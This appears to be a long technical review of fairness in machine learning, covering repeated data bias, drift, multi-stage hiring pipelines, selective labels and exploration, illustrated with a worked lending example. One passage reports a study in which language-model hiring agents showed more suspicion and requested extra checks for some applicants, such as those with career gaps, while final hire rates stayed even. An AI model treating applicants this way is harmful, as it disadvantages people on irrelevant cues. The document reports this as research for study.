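All the probabilities are calculated from the damaged data. The weights give both groups the same weighted share of positive labels. If only a few of a group's positive records survive, each gets a larger weight, so together they still substantially influence training.

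Sharma's theorem covers the case in which a share β of the disadvantaged group's positives survives and nothing else changes, or the same for its negatives. Let α be the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and label in the undamaged data, divided by the size of the largest. Then, for any classifier,

α²/4 × true error ≤ reweighted error on the damaged data ≤ 4/α × true error.

The proof works because random deletion doesn't change the mix of people within a combination. It changes only how much each combination counts, and the weights keep that within limits that don't depend on β.

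A second theorem concerns the classifier that makes the fewest reweighted errors on N damaged records. With probability at least 1 − ρ, its true error is at most

16/α³ × error of h\* + 16/(α³β) × √(ln(2/ρ)/(2N)).

The number of records needed to shrink the last term to a given size grows as 1/β². More records don't shrink the first term. Even if the four combinations are equally large (α = 1), it is 16 times the error of h\*, so the bound is useless to the lender unless h\* is wrong in fewer than one in 16 cases. For the three-grade lender, α is 80/480, or one sixth, and the multiplier is 3,456.

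The second theorem also lacks a term for how flexible the classifier is. A model that memorises its training records can make no errors on them and still be wrong about every new applicant, so the bound can't hold for every type of model. The first theorem, the one that helps explain the stable results, doesn't have this problem, but neither theorem covers mislabelling.

### Wrong groups, imperfect training and uneven damage

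The theory assumes that the lender knows everyone's group. Suppose instead that the lender in the round-27 example mislabels 5 percent of the other group as disadvantaged. These people add 12 or 13 repayments, whose records stay accurate. They account for about a third of the repayments listed for the disadvantaged group by round 10, and 95 percent by round 27. The constraint then mostly compares members of the other group with each other, which doesn't help if the two groups need different rules.

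Real methods may tolerate milder errors of this kind. Sharma cites a benchmark by Avijit Ghosh, Pablo Kvitca and Christo Wilson, *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023), in which reweighing and exponentiated gradient also stayed stable when group membership was noisy.

The theory also assumes that training finds the best fair classifier. Exponentiated gradient and grid search pursue the same kind of constraint, but exponentiated gradient mixes several classifiers at random, while grid search picks a single one. On Adult, the average gap in true positive rates is 1.6 points with exponentiated gradient and 16.9 points with grid search. A lender could therefore meet every other condition for recovery and still fail to recover h\* because of its training method.

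The most fragile assumption is that damage depends only on a person's group and label. Suppose a fault affects only the middling applicants in the three-grade lender's disadvantaged group and records 60 percent of their repayments as defaults. Their recorded repayment rate falls from 60 percent to 24 percent, below the weak applicants' 30 percent, so they look riskier than the weak applicants. The most accurate equal-opportunity classifier on this file rejects all 40 middling applicants and accepts about 42 weak ones, of whom 29 default. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of the wrong repayment rates more precise.

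### When the applicants change too

In most systems the people change as well as the records. Researchers call this drift. It includes covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes, and concept shift, in which people with the same features become more or less likely to have a positive label.

One kind of drift leaves equal opportunity intact. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study changes in a group's base rate that leave the mix of features among its positives, and among its negatives, as it was. A fixed classifier then keeps its true and false positive rates. Its acceptance rate does change, because it equals

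π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

where π is the base rate. The three-grade lender's h\* accepts 80 percent of those who repay and 30 percent of those who default. If the disadvantaged group's base rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, its acceptance rate falls from 60 to 50 percent, which breaks demographic parity. Equal opportunity still holds, but the old classifier is no longer the best one, because the group's middling applicants now repay only 40 percent of the time.

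Drift also makes old records less useful, which is a problem for a lender already short of data. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how far back training data should go. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the difference in AUC between groups. In simulations, a longer history reduced AUC when the data contained concept shift, and widened the gap between groups when only one group had shifted. They then predicted which of 1,307,789 students at 23 US community colleges would return for a second year. Adding older records helped at some colleges, made little difference at others and eventually did harm at the rest. The gap in AUC tended to be larger where concept shift differed more between groups, but unequal covariate shift didn't predict the gap. Similarly, Deho and colleagues (2025) found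 in *Is It Still Fair?* that the size of a drift in the data did not correlate with the unfairness that followed.

Using only the newest records has drawbacks too. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) predicted dangerous weeks of high blood sugar for 496 young people with diabetes. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, under four retraining policies.

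| Groups compared by | Never retrain | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues write that training on the latest batch consistently widened disparities. This holds in their averages for three of the comparisons, but for sex, training on the latest batch gave the smallest gap.

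Retraining for overall performance doesn't reliably repair unfairness. Davis and colleagues followed their surgical models through 2023 and compared the originals with versions recalibrated whenever the predicted risks drifted from the observed ones. They measured accuracy, calibration and several error rates by race and sex. For hospital readmission, the updates returned the accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both without closing the gap. *Time to Fake It* (2026) measured fairness in deepfake detectors that learned from eleven image generators in sequence. Equal opportunity mostly got worse, while demographic parity sometimes improved and sometimes worsened.

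Optimising for fairness alone can reduce accuracy. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applicants and introduced a shift that linked age to income and to loan approval. Retraining for accuracy worsened demographic parity, and retraining for parity reduced accuracy. Some conflict between the two goals was unavoidable because the shift gave the age groups different approval rates in the true labels.

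Other researchers try to time the correction better. In *ABCinML*, Almuzaini, Pennock and Bhatt (2022) proposed an early method that forecasts the next batch's mix of groups and labels from a moving average of recent batches, then blends the reweighing weights for the current batch with those for the forecast. They measured AUC, the gaps in acceptance, true positive and false positive rates, and how much these all varied over time, and called the results promising. In *DriftFair*, Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrain only when drift harms fairness, and add synthetic examples in the regions where the model does badly. They measured accuracy, equal opportunity and demographic parity on US census and COMPAS data, and report that the method preserved fairness.

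Both methods treat the recorded labels as correct. If a group's recorded repayments fall, neither method can distinguish a real drop in repayment from less accurate records.

### Checking a small sample of records

A lender could settle that question by checking some of the records, for example against bank statements. In the round-27 example, if the lender checked a random 450 of the disadvantaged group's original members, about 225 would be people who repaid. That is enough to measure the true positive rate with a standard error of 2 points in any round, whereas the lender would need 186,000 records if it used the damaged file.

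The lender could also use the checks to correct its cut-off directly. After t rounds, a person whose true chance of repaying is exactly 1/2 has a listed chance of

k_t/(k_t + f_t + n_t),

so the lender should accept members of the disadvantaged group whose listed chance is at least this high. Under the three-grade lender's one-in-three fault, the cut-off after five rounds is 6.6 percent. Strong, middling and weak applicants have listed rates of 11.9, 7.9 and 4.0 percent, so the corrected rule gives h\*. Training under equal opportunity already fails in that round.

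The lender can estimate this cut-off with little work when no records have disappeared. In that case, the file lists about 16 repayments and 184 defaults for the group, and about 104 of those defaults were actually repaid. If the lender checks 100 listed defaults at random, it should find about 57 that were repaid. Finding at least 46 puts the cut-off in the right place, and a random sample would rarely contain fewer.

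The ranking is harder to correct. Only about three of the 40 middling applicants and three of the 80 weak ones still have a listed repayment, too few to show reliably which grade is better. The lender would have to add the corrected outcomes to its training data and might need to check more outcomes.

Checking the file also can't reveal records that have disappeared from it. To find them, the lender needs a separate list, such as its ledger of past loans, but no list shows whether the people it refused would have repaid.

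Asiaee and Aryan propose a way to track base rates without new labels if the lender starts with one accurate dataset. If h\* accepts 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters, and now accepts 50 percent of the group's applicants, the base rate must be (50 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 40 percent. The estimate is wrong if the features of repayers or defaulters have also changed.

The experiments by Sharma and colleagues somewhat support putting effort into correct data. Logistic regression trained on the undamaged data was often both fairer and more accurate than fair classifiers trained on damaged data. But it was trained on the whole undamaged training set, so this doesn't show that a small undamaged sample would be enough.

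A lender that keeps the fairness constraint can still use checks to detect when the constraint starts to do harm. With two equal groups, δ = 0.1 and a tenth of listed repayments mislabelled per round, equal opportunity recovers h\* only while the kept share is above one ninth. The share falls below that threshold between round 20, when it is 12.2 percent, and round 21, when it is 10.9 percent. With a small sample, the lender couldn't distinguish those two rounds, but it could easily distinguish round 5, when the share is 59 percent, from round 40, when it is 1.5 percent.

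## What changes when people pass through several selection stages?

So far, the lender has decided on each application once, but many organisations decide in stages. An employer screens résumés, interviews some of the applicants, hires some of those and later promotes a few. This is a selection pipeline, and people drop out at each stage. It differs from a data-processing pipeline, which consists of the steps behind a model's decisions: cleaning the records, drawing a sample, training the model and adjusting its outputs. Some records may be dropped during these steps, but the finished model can still be used to assess every applicant.

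Sharma and Deshpande's repeated-bias model describes the steps in a data-processing pipeline that change the data. It fits a cleaning or sampling step well if that step drops or relabels records at rates that depend only on a person's group and current label. It leaves out training and output adjustment, which change the decision rule instead.

The model fits a selection pipeline less well. A screening test resembles under-representation if an applicant's chance of passing depends only on group and true qualification, although the test filters both groups. But a real résumé screen depends on the résumé's contents, so the qualified people who pass may not be the random sample of all qualified people that the theory requires. Even if an employer recovers h\* for its last stage, it can apply it only to the applicants who reach that stage.

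### Two fair stages, one unfair process

Suppose two groups of applicants each include 100 people who would do a job well. In the disadvantaged group, 50 of these people have a strong résumé, compared with 80 in the other group, perhaps because fewer of them had help writing one. The employer interviews 90 percent of the people with strong résumés in each group and nobody else. It then hires two thirds of the good candidates it interviewed.

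| | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, have a strong résumé | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, get an interview | 45 | 72 |
| Of these, get the job | 30 | 48 |

Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard. In both groups, the screening stage passes 90 percent of applicants with a strong résumé, which is its positive label, and the hiring stage accepts two thirds of the good candidates who reach it. But over the whole process, someone who would do the job well has a 30 percent chance of being hired in one group and a 48 percent chance in the other.

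In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) identified this problem and proved when it can't occur. Both stages have to use the final label (here, whether the person would do the job well). If good candidates have the same chance of an interview in each group, and good candidates who are interviewed have the same chance of being hired, then their overall chance of being hired is also the same, because it is the product of the two rates.

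The employer could achieve this by also interviewing 27 of the disadvantaged group's 50 good candidates with weak résumés. It would then interview 72 good candidates from each group and hire 48. Finding those 27 is hard because the employer doesn't know how the people it screened out would have performed. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) addresses a related problem, in which features from later stages, such as interview results, are also missing for people rejected earlier.

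A fairer second stage can't fully make up for the first. Even if the employer hired all 45 good candidates it interviewed from the disadvantaged group, a good candidate from that group would still have less than a 48 percent chance of being hired. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to hire fewer good candidates from the other group.

Deliberate preferences also multiply across stages. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the employer makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants on average. If it then hires without a preference, it hires an average of 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority applicants. If it applies the same preference only when hiring, it interviews 18 and 2 on average but still hires 1.5 and 0.5. Bower and colleagues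 suggest that the public might accept a preference for interviews more readily than one for jobs.

This works only if the additional interviewees do as well in the second stage as everyone else. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show why they may not, even when the hiring manager is unbiased. In their model, an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women from a pool with more men, so it has to set a lower cut-off for women. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, half of those hired are women. If the two rankings are identical, the manager turns down the additional women and the balanced shortlist has no effect.

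Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated both rankings from the records of 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies, then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs with fewer female than male applicants. Women made up 31 percent of applicants, 50 percent of the shortlist and 41 percent of finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, only 36 percent of finalists were women. The estimates use résumés and job descriptions, so they miss what managers learn in interviews, and the real rankings may be less similar. They propose shortlisting competitive candidates whom the manager would probably overlook. In their simulations, this produced more diverse hires with little loss of quality.

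### Unfairness between similar people

Equal opportunity compares groups, while individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that two stages can each satisfy this requirement even when the whole process treats similar people as differently as possible.

In a small version of their example, a company divides ten equally good candidates into five pairs and hires one pair at random. The hiring is fair because everyone has a one-in-five chance. If the first pair is hired, both members later get a full bonus, but any other pair gets nothing. This bonus rule also passes a fairness check within the team, because colleagues always receive the same amount. Yet two of the ten candidates are certain to get a bonus if hired, while the other eight are certain to get none.

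Their more realistic case is a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. If the company usually puts minority candidates on teams with a stronger majority candidate, the minority candidates will rarely be promoted. The company might do this maliciously, or because it wants every minority employee to have a mentor.

The result is compatible with the multiplication rule because the second stage meets a weaker condition. Bower and colleagues compare the groups' chances among everyone who might reach that stage. Dwork and colleagues compare only people on the same team, so their condition doesn't cover differences between teams.

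They conclude that whoever designs the first stage needs to know something about the later ones. It is enough to know a limit on how differently the later rule may treat similar people on different teams. The first stage must then give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team, where two teams are of the same kind if the later rule has to treat them alike. If the later rule ignores the rest of the team, fair selection at the first stage is enough.

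In the bonus example, the company could promise that an equally good replacement for one team member would get the same bonus. With five fixed pairs, this promise changes nothing, because no two pairs differ by only one person. If the company draws any two of the ten candidates at random, every possible pair can be reached from any other by replacing one person at a time. The promise then means that everyone hired gets the same bonus, though the company can still choose the amount later.

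Such coordination is difficult when different firms run the stages. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes commercial AI tools for every part of hiring, from writing job descriptions to predicting which employees will stay. It argues that the dependencies between these tools spread responsibility and let discrimination persist.

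### The cost of being fair at every stage

An employer can require fairness at every stage (local fairness) or only in the final outcome (global fairness). *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) shows that local fairness implies global fairness, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, when every stage uses the same final label. The reverse doesn't hold, because a later stage can compensate for unfairness at an earlier one.

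The paper compares global and local fairness by precision, the share of selected people who are good candidates. Its "price of local fairness" is the best precision under global fairness divided by the best under local fairness. In two-stage experiments on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data, with 30 percent of people selected at the end, this ratio was as high as 1.6. The paper describes this as a 60 percent reduction in precision, but a ratio of 1.6 means a reduction of 37.5 percent, for example from 80 percent to 50 percent.

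Requiring only global fairness also has a drawback. In some experiments, it left a gap of up to 60 percentage points between the groups at the first stage. When the employer knew people's group from the start, local fairness usually reduced the quality of selection less, but global fairness alone tended to leave larger gaps at the first stage. These calculations assume that the employer knows the true statistics of both groups, which an employer with biased records does not.

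In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that equal opportunity at every stage does not reduce precision. In their model, the employer knows how often each test passes qualified and unqualified people in each group. It keeps its existing tests and changes only the chances that people who pass or fail will move on.

For example, suppose a test passes all qualified people in group A and 80 percent of those in group B, along with half of the unqualified people in both. The employer can achieve equal opportunity by promoting everyone who passes from group B and a random 80 percent of those who pass from group A. Blum and colleagues call this the opportunity ratio policy and prove that no other equal-opportunity policy has higher precision. If the groups are the same size and half of each is qualified, precision is 64 percent. If the employer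 instead promoted everyone who passes from group A and everyone in group B, including those who fail, precision would be 57 percent.

Local fairness can still reduce recall (the true positive rate). In one of their two-stage examples, the first test passes three quarters of group A's qualified people and none of its unqualified people. The second test passes half of group A's qualified people and a quarter of the unqualified. For group B, the pass rates of the two tests are swapped. The table assumes 16 qualified people in each group. No unqualified person gets through under any of the three policies.

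| Policy | Qualified people who get through, per group |
|---|---|
| Use only the more accurate test for each group | 12 |
| Best policy with equal opportunity at both stages | 9 |
| Require everyone to pass both tests | 6 |

Blum and colleagues give the first and last results, and the middle one follows from their definitions. To keep out every unqualified person, the employer can promote at most three quarters of group A's qualified people at the first stage. Local fairness then requires the same rate for group B. At the second stage, group B has the three-quarters limit and group A must match it, so nine sixteenths of the qualified people in each group pass both stages.

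The two papers' results on precision differ because Emelianov and colleagues fix the number of people selected. The employer in Blum and colleagues' model can keep its precision by promoting fewer people and finding more applicants. If it had a fixed number of places to fill, it would have to accept weaker candidates.

The opportunity ratio policy also requires the employer to treat groups differently. Blum and colleagues show that a fair policy that ignores group membership can be much worse, and sometimes has to bypass every test. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2020), in *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness*, prove that if tests are noisier for one group, an employer can't get equal outcomes by giving everyone the same number of tests and applying the same rule. It can equalise the error rates by giving that group more tests.

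### What audits of hiring pipelines find

An overall comparison can hide differences within a pipeline. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, review the results and send a shortlist to the employer. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 79 percent of men's. Non-binary candidates' overall rate was 30 percent of men's, though this estimate is based on 285 cases.

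These figures compare selection rates, so they can't show whether the process satisfies equal opportunity. The data don't include candidates' skills or qualifications, and the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist. It also keeps no record of the people the platform's search left out and doesn't know how the platform ranks people. The agency therefore lacks the information about other stages that Dwork and colleagues' approach would require.

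*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring committees made up of language-model agents. Three agents screened each résumé, and three others decided on those that passed. The researchers varied cues such as the applicant's name, university or career gaps while keeping experience and skills the same. Comparing versions of the same applicant tests something close to individual fairness across the whole pipeline.

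In 311,494 records from three language models, final hire rates were fairly even, but the agents treated applicants differently before the final decision. For example, when an applicant had a career gap, the agents' private assessments contained more expressions of suspicion, and they requested more sceptical checks. By the researchers' measure, unequal treatment was 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong in the process as in the outcomes. This ratio depends on how they converted votes, scores and keyword counts to a common scale, and nobody carried out the requested checks. Repairs aimed at these problems reduced the combined measure by 72 percent and changed the hire rate by less than 2 percentage points.

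Audits like Galdón-Clavell's can locate a gap, but experiments can more easily show how changing one stage would affect the final result. *Better Together* (2025) randomised which applicants were invited to an AI interview before a recruiter reviewed them. The hiring managers didn't know who had been invited, so comparing their later decisions could show the effect of the additional stage.

### Combining fairness methods in data processing

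In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested whether combining several fairness methods in a data-processing pipeline helps. They used two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing methods, each alone and in all 50 combinations across stages. With a baseline that used no method, this gave 60 pipelines. They ran each pipeline on three random splits of each of the Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets. All pipelines used logistic regression and the methods' default settings.

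The table compares the average results with no method and with three. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

| | No method | Three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Group gaps smaller than 1 percentage point | 2% | 12% |
| F1 score, privileged group | 69% | 61% |
| F1 score, unprivileged group | 63% | 49% |
| Favourable predictions, unprivileged group | 34% | 44% |

Across all fairness measures, combining two methods did better than using one in more than half of the comparisons, but combining three did no better than two. Three methods also had lower accuracy or F1 scores than two in 75 percent of comparisons. One combination of three was most often among the best, but replacing its post-processing method produced the combination that was most often among the worst.

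Narrowing the gap between groups didn't always make anyone better off. On the Adult data, Ghai and colleagues looked at 13 pipelines that reduced the gap in false negative rate (the share of people with positive labels whom the model rejects). In 10 of them, the rate rose for at least one group.

Ghai and colleagues also argue that combining methods makes it easier to achieve both fairness and a high F1 score. They found that higher F1 scores went with larger group gaps when they used no method, and that this correlation weakened as they added methods. But the baseline correlation rests on only 12 results, three from each dataset, so it may mostly reflect differences between the datasets. The correlation can also weaken while F1 scores fall, as they report happened.

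Two later projects extend this work. *The more the merrier* (2025) combines pairs of methods for credit scoring, and *FairSelect* (2026) compares 12 methods separately and together.

Like the earlier experiments on these datasets, *Cascaded Debiasing* can't show whether a combination of methods recovers h\*. The single-round theory shows how a second method can undo the first. Suppose a lender recovers h\* by training under equal opportunity on data with mislabelled repayments. If it then used post-processing to impose equalized odds on the same data, it would have to abandon h\*.

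## What if outcomes are recorded only for the people accepted?

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem called selective labels. Courts have the same problem because a defendant held in jail has no chance to reoffend. Unlike in the repeated-bias model, the lender's own classifier determines which outcomes are recorded, so its mistakes this year limit what it can learn next year.

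### An error that retraining never corrects

The three-grade lender's file records one in three of the disadvantaged group's repaid loans as defaults. The lender trains its classifier only for accuracy, so it accepts the group's strong applicants and refuses the middling ones. Suppose the data supplier then repairs the fault, and every new record is accurate.

| Disadvantaged group | Strong | Middling | Weak |
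|---|---|---|---|
| Real repayment rate | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Recorded rate when the supplier repairs the fault | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| New loans per year | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded rate after many years of accurate records | Close to 90% | 40% | 20% |

The lender corrects its estimate for strong applicants but gets no new information about middling ones. Every year it refuses 40 of them, 24 of whom would have repaid. If the fault had affected the same records twice before the repair, the lender would have refused the whole group and corrected nothing.

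Overestimates don't last like this. If the file showed weak applicants repaying 60 percent of the time, the lender would accept all 80 and see 56 of them default. Even if these results were averaged with an equal number of old records, the recorded repayment rate would drop to 45 percent, and the lender would refuse weak applicants the next year.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result. It considers a lender that starts with a stricter rule than the best one and never updates it to accept anyone the previous rule refused. The lender therefore always refuses someone the best rule would accept. Some models do accept new kinds of people by extrapolating from those they have seen, but the extrapolation may be wrong.

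In a simulation based on US credit scores, Kilbertus and colleagues had a bank lend only to people above a starting score, train a model on whether they repaid, and then use the model to make lending decisions. The bank needed 70 percent of its loans to be repaid. Starting scores of 650 or higher produced models that satisfied demographic parity but were practically useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

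### Why equal opportunity doesn't reveal the problem

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero. Every repayer counted was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100 percent in every group. The lender's file, for example, lists 72 repayers in the disadvantaged group and 384 in the other group, all of them accepted.

The table compares three rules using the file that the lender's current rule produces. Each cell gives the true positive rate in the disadvantaged group, then in the other group.

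| Rule | Real rates | Rates measured on the file |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 60%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| h\* | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| Accept only strong applicants in both groups | 60%, 60% | 100%, 75% |

The current rule and h\* can't be told apart using the file, and a rule with equal rates looks unfair on it. Training under equal opportunity therefore leaves the current rule in place. Applicants of every grade in the file repay more often than not, so accepting all of them is the most accurate choice and satisfies the constraint. The file contains no middling applicants from the disadvantaged group, so it provides no evidence for accepting them.

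In the repeated-bias model, the chance that a record survives depends only on group and label, so the file preserves true positive rates. Under selective labels, that chance depends on the applicant's features and the previous classifier, so the file includes every strong applicant's outcome but no middling applicant's. The repeated bias distorts everyone's repayment rate but keeps the ranking, whereas selective labels leave the rates of accepted grades correct and provide no rates for the others. The rates for accepted grades are reliable only if the lender decides from recorded features. If a loan officer also relies on an unrecorded impression, the middling applicants who get loans may be unusually likely to repay.

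An equal opportunity constraint could have prevented the original mistake. With outcomes for all 200 members of the group, it would have recovered h\* in the first year despite the one-in-three fault. But a real lender would have all those outcomes only if it had once lent to everyone.

Other fairness measures can mislead too. Accuracy parity compares how often decisions are correct in each group. Among accepted people, the current rule is right for 90 percent of the disadvantaged group and 80 percent of the other. Among all applicants, the figures are 72 and 76 percent, so the rule is actually less accurate for the disadvantaged group.

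### Estimating the missing outcomes

A lender could use a second model to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid, then measure fairness with known outcomes for accepted people and predicted ones for the rest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows how errors in these predictions distort the result. For each group,

measured true positive rate = real true positive rate × (1 − rε/φ).

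In this formula, r is the share of the group the lender refuses, ε is the average prediction error (prediction minus truth) among the refused, and φ is the share of the group with a positive label, known or predicted. This r is different from the disadvantaged group's share of applicants. The lender knows how many accepted people repaid, so prediction errors affect only the denominator, the total number of repayers.

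Suppose the lender fills in the missing outcomes with its old rates of 40 and 20 percent. It then predicts that 32 of the 120 refused members of the disadvantaged group would have repaid, when 48 actually would have. Adding the 72 known repayers gives a total of 104 instead of 120, so the measured true positive rate is 69 percent instead of 60. If the lender's predictions for the other group are correct, the gap appears to be 11 points instead of 20. The underestimate that caused the refusals also makes them look fairer. If the lender predicted that no refused applicant in either group would have repaid, the measured gap would again be zero.

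For accuracy parity, the measured gap equals the real gap minus the difference between the groups' values of rε. For qualification parity, which compares the groups' base rates, the measured gap equals the real gap plus that difference.

The paper derives conditions that keep the real equal opportunity gap below a chosen limit ω. Let v be the larger of the two groups' values of rε/φ. The measured gap and the difference between the two groups' values must each be at most (1 − v)ω/2. If ω is 5 points, neither can exceed 2.5 points, even when v is zero. In the lender's example, the difference between the groups' values is 15 points.

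The lender can't observe ε, because ε concerns people who were refused. The paper estimates it from people accepted under current or earlier policies, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. This works only if everyone who might be refused also had some chance of acceptance, but middling applicants in the disadvantaged group had none.

The proof of the final guarantee also contains a mistake. It derives only an upper limit on the error ε, then uses that as a limit on the error's size in either direction. The average underestimate of 13 points in the lender's example satisfies an upper limit of +1 point, even though its size is much greater than 1 point. The guarantee needs a separate limit on underestimates.

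The paper's algorithm, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. SELLF penalises the policy when the measured gap is too large, and also when accepted and refused people become too different. The second penalty pushes the policy to accept a wider range of people.

The researchers tested SELLF in simulations built from real data. In the lending simulation, an applicant's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. In the school simulation, based on a Brazilian national exam, an organisation selects students for a preparatory course. The table gives results under equal opportunity, with gaps in percentage points. Each method started with resources of 1,000.

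| Method | Lending gap | Lending resources | School gap | School resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no fairness penalty) | 38 | 1,625 | 27 | 1,211 |
| POCAR | 37 | 1,627 | 27 | 1,211 |
| ELBERT | 30 | 1,630 | 31 | 1,227 |
| FOCOPS | 41 | 1,627 | 5 | 1,212 |
| POCAR with everyone's true labels | 5 | 1,157 | 5 | 1,139 |
| SELLF | 3 | 1,246 | 4 | 1,161 |

POCAR has a fairness penalty but behaves like PPO when it has only accepted people's labels, as expected if the gap it penalizes is always zero. SELLF nearly eliminates the gap in lending, but its gain over the starting resources is 246, compared with 625 for PPO. A variant that rejects anyone with an acceptance chance below 25 percent had a gap of 5 points and a gain of 326, although the theory doesn't cover it.

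SELLF didn't always do best. When the fairness goal in lending was accuracy parity, its gap averaged 7 points, compared with 4 for PPO. The researchers trained each method once and repeated only the evaluation, so we can't tell how much the results depend on chance during training. In a bail simulation, FOCOPS and the SELLF variant achieved an equal opportunity gap of zero by releasing almost nobody.

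### Accepting some people at random

The lender can get the missing outcomes by accepting some people its model would refuse, which researchers call exploration. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the lender doesn't need to accept everyone, as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan. It can correct for the unequal chances by weighting each outcome by 1 divided by that person's chance of acceptance. With unlimited data, it can then get as close as it likes to the best policy. Their proof uses demographic parity as the fairness goal, but the same weights also correct the true positive rate.

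If the three-grade lender keeps accepting the disadvantaged group's strong applicants and gives everyone else in the group a 10 percent chance of a loan, it makes 12 extra loans in an average year, 4 to middling applicants and 8 to weak ones. About 5 are repaid and 7 default. The lender counts each of these outcomes ten times, so the repayments represent the 48 refused people who would have repaid. It then correctly measures the current rule's true positive rate as about 60 percent, or 72 of the 120 people who would repay.

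With so few extra loans, the estimate is unreliable. The number of repayments among them typically varies by about 2 from year to year, which is enough to move the measured rate anywhere from roughly 51 to 73 percent. A smaller chance of acceptance would reduce the yearly losses but make the estimate noisier, because each outcome would count for more.

Kilbertus and colleagues also tested exploration on the COMPAS data, without a fairness constraint. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had higher total utility, even after counting losses from exploring, and they had smaller gaps in acceptance rates throughout. But the experiment treats the COMPAS data as ground truth, and the researchers acknowledge that the data probably suffer from selective labels themselves.

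### Limiting who gets a test loan

Most of the cost in the lender's example comes from weak applicants. The lender would have to explore for ten years to see the outcomes of 40 middling applicants, making about 120 extra loans, of which 72 would default. If it explored only among middling applicants, it could make 40 loans in one year, of which 16 would default. There is about an 87 percent chance that more than half of the 40 would repay, which would suggest that the recorded repayment rate of 40 percent was too low. If the true rate were 40 percent, about 16 would repay and 24 would default.

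*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) develops this idea for applicants ranked by a single score. A lender estimates how scores are distributed among repayers and defaulters in each group. If it learns only from accepted people and treats them as representative, it overestimates the scores of both repayers and defaulters, because its data leave out people with low scores. Accepting some applicants at every score eventually corrects this, but it means lending to people who are very unlikely to repay.

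Their method sets a floor below the current cut-off. The lender accepts everyone above the cut-off and, with some probability, people between the floor and the cut-off. It chooses the floor by these steps:

1. It picks a reference point in its estimate of the defaulters' scores, such as the median.
2. It sets the floor so that, according to the estimate, half of the defaulters between the floor and the cut-off score below the reference point.
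3. It makes the loans and moves the reference point to the median of the defaulters it observes in that range.

For example, if the cut-off is at the 80th percentile of the estimated defaulters' scores and the reference point is at the 50th, the floor is at the 20th. Moving the reference point to the 60th percentile raises the floor to the 40th. Fewer high-risk people then get loans, but the lender learns more slowly.

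Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if each distribution has a single peak and only one unknown parameter, exploration never stops, and the cut-off stays between the reference points for defaulters and repayers. In their simulations, unrestricted exploration led to fewer wrong decisions in total, but bounded exploration did better when the penalty for a mistake increased the further a person's score was below the cut-off.

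The bound can also exclude the people the lender most needs to test. Suppose a data fault has lowered the recorded repayment rate of middling applicants to 24 percent, below the 30 percent recorded for weak applicants. A lender exploring just below its cut-off would test weak applicants, confirm that they usually default, and might never reach the middling ones.

A fairness constraint can slow the correction. Equal opportunity often lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off, which leaves a narrower range for exploration below it. Yang and colleagues prove that the group's estimates then improve more slowly, although the lower cut-off gives more people loans. Small groups can also provide too little data to complete the correction. In a test on US income data under equal opportunity, the non-White group had only 1,080 high earners, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the data ran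 out. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) extends the method with intermediate actions and analyses how bounded exploration affects fairness.

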